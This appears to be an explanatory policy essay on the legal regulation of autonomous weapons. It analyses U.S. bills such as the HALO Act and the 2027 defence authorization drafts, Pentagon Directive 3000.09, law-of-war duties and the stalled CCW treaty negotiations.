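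The bill leaves gaps, though. An air route over water is not a densely populated area and may not count as infrastructure, so a ship stationed near one, as the Vincennes was in 1988, might keep its exemption. Officials would also review the weapon before fielding it, but its surroundings change every time the ship sails, so they would have to judge it by the most crowded place it was likely to go.

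A weapon limited to attacking objects can still kill people if those objects include crewed aircraft. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, defines a "materiel target" as a weapon, military vehicle, vessel, aircraft or other military object, and excludes individuals. A fighter jet with two people inside still counts as materiel. Shooting down an enemy jet is normally lawful, so the weapon's legality doesn't depend on the claim that it targets only objects. That claim matters to people who oppose machines selecting human targets, because the crew will probably die whether the software calls the target a person or a plane.

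The argument that people have too little time to decide is also weaker here. A jet flying at 250 metres a second from 100 kilometres away needs nearly seven minutes to reach the ship. It may launch a missile well before that, but the ship's crew often has time to radio the jet or check its identity. A sensible exemption would cover munitions and uncrewed aircraft but require a person's approval to fire on anything that might have a crew. Even this rule would not have saved the British Tornado shot down in 2003, because the Patriot system had classified it as a missile.

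The premise about area applies to weapons with very different ranges. Gillibrand's bill defines "local defense" as the defence of a defined area or a valuable asset for a defined period, without setting a maximum distance. A gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres covers about 7 square kilometres, while an interceptor with a range of 100 kilometres covers about 31,000, more than 4,000 times as much. Both may be used to defend a single ship.

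Most of the argument no longer holds if the software is moved to an attack drone. Suppose engineers take a program that recognises incoming drones, retrain it to recognise trucks and put it on a drone that searches a road for three hours. The trucks have drivers, the search area moves, jamming may cut the operator off, and nobody dies if the drone waits a minute for approval. Good results at sea would be weak evidence of how well the software would work on the road. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, so it should not carry over to the new use. The HALO Act would also require a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets changed materially.

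A military might try to avoid the review by calling the drone semi-autonomous, as it could with Anduril's Altius. The bill would exempt semi-autonomous weapons only if they are incapable of working autonomously, so changing the orders for how the drone is used would not exempt it.

The bill's exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels fits the argument badly, because a delay in defending them usually means losing only equipment. The exception for populated areas doesn't apply to these weapons, so a gun protecting an empty boat in a crowded harbour could be exempt from the review that a gun protecting 300 sailors would need. It would make more sense to review the first gun and exempt the second.

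### What the law of war requires people to judge

Even an exempt weapon must be used lawfully. The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to attack only fighters and military objects. People build a target profile on the inference that anything producing certain sensor readings will be military, and someone has to judge whether that inference still holds where and when the weapon is used. The law also protects fighters who have surrendered, and a gun that measures only speed and heading cannot recognise a surrender.

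Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a Harpy drone is searching for a radar beside a clinic, and its commander expects three civilian deaths. Destroying the radar may bring a large military advantage if 40 aircraft are due to fly past it tonight. If headquarters cancels the raid, that advantage nearly disappears while the expected harm stays the same. The drone still attacks, because the radar signal has not changed.

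Software could perhaps estimate how many people are near a radar, and a commander could set a maximum number in advance. The commander would still be making the judgment, but for a whole class of targets and before anyone knew the value of each one. A limit of three deaths could be too high for one radar and too low for another. The judgment is much easier for incoming missiles at sea, because the advantage of stopping one hardly varies and there are usually few civilians nearby.

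Attackers must take precautions to protect civilians before and during an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about what this last duty means for a weapon that nobody can recall. Artillery shells are lawful even though nobody can recall them, but the comparison becomes weaker the longer a weapon flies. A shell lands within a minute or two of the decision to attack, while a loitering munition may search for hours.

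Weapons review is the earliest stage of human control. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to know how it behaves in those circumstances, so their legal conclusion depends on test results. Retraining the weapon's classifier may require a new review. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure, and most publish little about their reviews.

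Because these duties fall on people, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* holds that a weapon need not make legal determinations, as long as the people using it comply with the law. That seems right, but it makes the timing of the human decision more important. A person has to make all the legal judgments, and with a Harpy the last opportunity to make them is before launch.

### Whether existing law is enough

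Those who think existing law is enough point out that its duties apply to every weapon, including future ones, and that it already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. They say a new treaty could set definitions that technology soon makes outdated, and that the states most likely to misuse autonomous weapons might not join it. They also argue that it could discourage the development of weapons that would reduce civilian harm.

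The other side argues that the drafters of these laws assumed a person would choose each target, or at least know roughly what a shot would hit. The law does not specify how long a commander's assessment remains valid, how large a search area can be or whether someone must be able to stop the weapon. Which precautions are "feasible" also depends on the equipment, so a military that buys a drone with no communications link may later argue that cancelling the attack was not feasible.

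Responsibility is another concern because most war crimes require intent or something close to it. If a drone kills civilians because of an error that nobody foresaw, the state may owe compensation even though no individual has committed a crime. That can happen with ordinary weapons too, but it could happen more often if people make fewer decisions about particular targets.

Both sides accept distinction, proportionality and precautions, and they disagree mainly about how much detail these principles need. The case for more detail is strongest for weapons that search a large area for a long time. With a ship's gun, a captain who follows the existing duties carefully will already limit where and when it fires. A new treaty would help with the wide-area weapons only if it set actual limits, because another flexible phrase would leave commanders with much the same uncertainty.

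### The American directive and its rewrite

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version requires two senior reviews for autonomous weapons that are not exempt. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it before fielding.

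The directive exempts four groups from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

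The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The 2026 defence act's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing of any waiver. Congress will not learn about exempt weapons this way, because they need no review and therefore no waiver. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has publicly disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

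The rules may soon change. The June 2026 presidential memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period ended on 3 September, and no new version seems to be public. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment. He warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. These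 risks don't mean that every rewrite would be worse than the current text. An annual review could add safeguards as easily as remove them, and the previous major revision took more than ten years.

In another order, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require companies that sell AI to the military to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon later took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If the order stands, suppliers will have little power to set a stricter standard of control than the government's.

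Written rules also do not guarantee compliance. In October 2026, GAO reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (reported in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition. Those guidelines are separate from the weapons directive, so the finding is indirect evidence of how well officials follow the directive.

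### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Much of the bill would write rules from the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer weaken them with a new policy. It would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets. It is debatable whether that includes a gun that follows hand-written rules, such as Phalanx.

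The bill goes further than the directive in several places. For each engagement or class of engagements, the department would have to identify one accountable commander, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. This resembles the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the weapon. But the bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and that officer might not understand it. The commander might be an admiral hundreds of miles away who has never seen the gun's controls.

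Another provision would forbid any weapon on an uncrewed platform to select and engage new targets after losing communications. The rule is clear and testable, and it would stop a jammed drone from seeking out targets on its own. But it has no exception for defence, so a gun on an uncrewed boat that lost its link could not fire at a missile unless an operator had already selected that missile. The bill would exempt the gun from senior review because it is defensive, but stop it from engaging new threats under jamming, when the boat might need it most. An exception for incoming munitions would solve this at little risk to people, provided the area was clear of civilian aircraft.

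### The 2027 defence bill

A separate bill is unlikely to become law, so members of Congress often try to add such rules to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee did so in the draft it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

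The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds verifiable requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation. The weapon must have fail-safes for manual control, give its controllers adequate data, and record how it selected targets. The draft also makes the existing senior review a legal requirement, creates a repository for failures and near misses, and forbids using autonomy or AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

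The draft, read strictly, would exclude weapons that nobody can reach after launch, such as the Harpy or the CAPTOR mine, because nobody could take manual control of them. The committee may not have intended this, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The near-miss repository looks like the most valuable addition because it would record cases like the empty console, which a count of accidents leaves out. The draft also gives the Pentagon's testing office more work in a year when the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

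The House passed its version on 22 July. In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to put strong safeguards in the final act. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it, before it became law.

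The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has several narrower sections on autonomy, including one on standards for networked autonomous weapons that protect against small drones and another on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Other sections cover the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, and a faster testing route for some programmes. Negotiators can rewrite or drop anything in a committee draft, so the committee's June framework is not a reliable guide to the final rules on human control.

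### The treaty talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have appointed a group of government experts to work on the issue. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the group has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The 2025 drafts link the new phrase to limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of use.

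The new wording combines the American term with the one treaty supporters prefer, which probably makes it easier to accept. But much of the disagreement remains, because American officials could read "context-appropriate" as their existing standard, while treaty supporters could read "control" as a duty to keep someone able to intervene. The limits on duration and area are more promising, because a captain could apply them to the gun at 2 p.m. However, they would need figures, or at least a method for choosing them, to bind anyone in practice.

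The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that delegates gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block a treaty mandate.

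The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. It also cited its earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Neither country supported immediate prohibitions, but their reasons differed. An American government could in principle accept detailed rules as long as they stayed voluntary, while Russia's position implies that no new rules of any kind are needed.

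Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty, so there are probably fewer than 98 firm supporters. According to Jurist, though, most participating governments believe that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

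The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale. It also wants them used only where civilians are absent and a person can supervise and intervene. A ship's gun could meet those conditions on the open sea but might not near an air route. A Harpy with no link would fail them because no one could intervene.

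Wide support for a ban does not mean that its supporters agree on what it would cover. Hepworth and colleagues note that China publicly backed a ban in 2018, but with criteria they consider technologically and logically implausible. A ban that covered only weapons nobody would build would not restrict any existing weapons.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The experts' task is now to draft an instrument, which gives Thöni's view some support. But the consensus rule will still apply when they finish, so either the United States or Russia could again block a binding result.

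States that want a treaty could then negotiate elsewhere, for instance through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start the process. States took a similar route in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines after talks under this convention produced weaker rules. A treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the mine ban.
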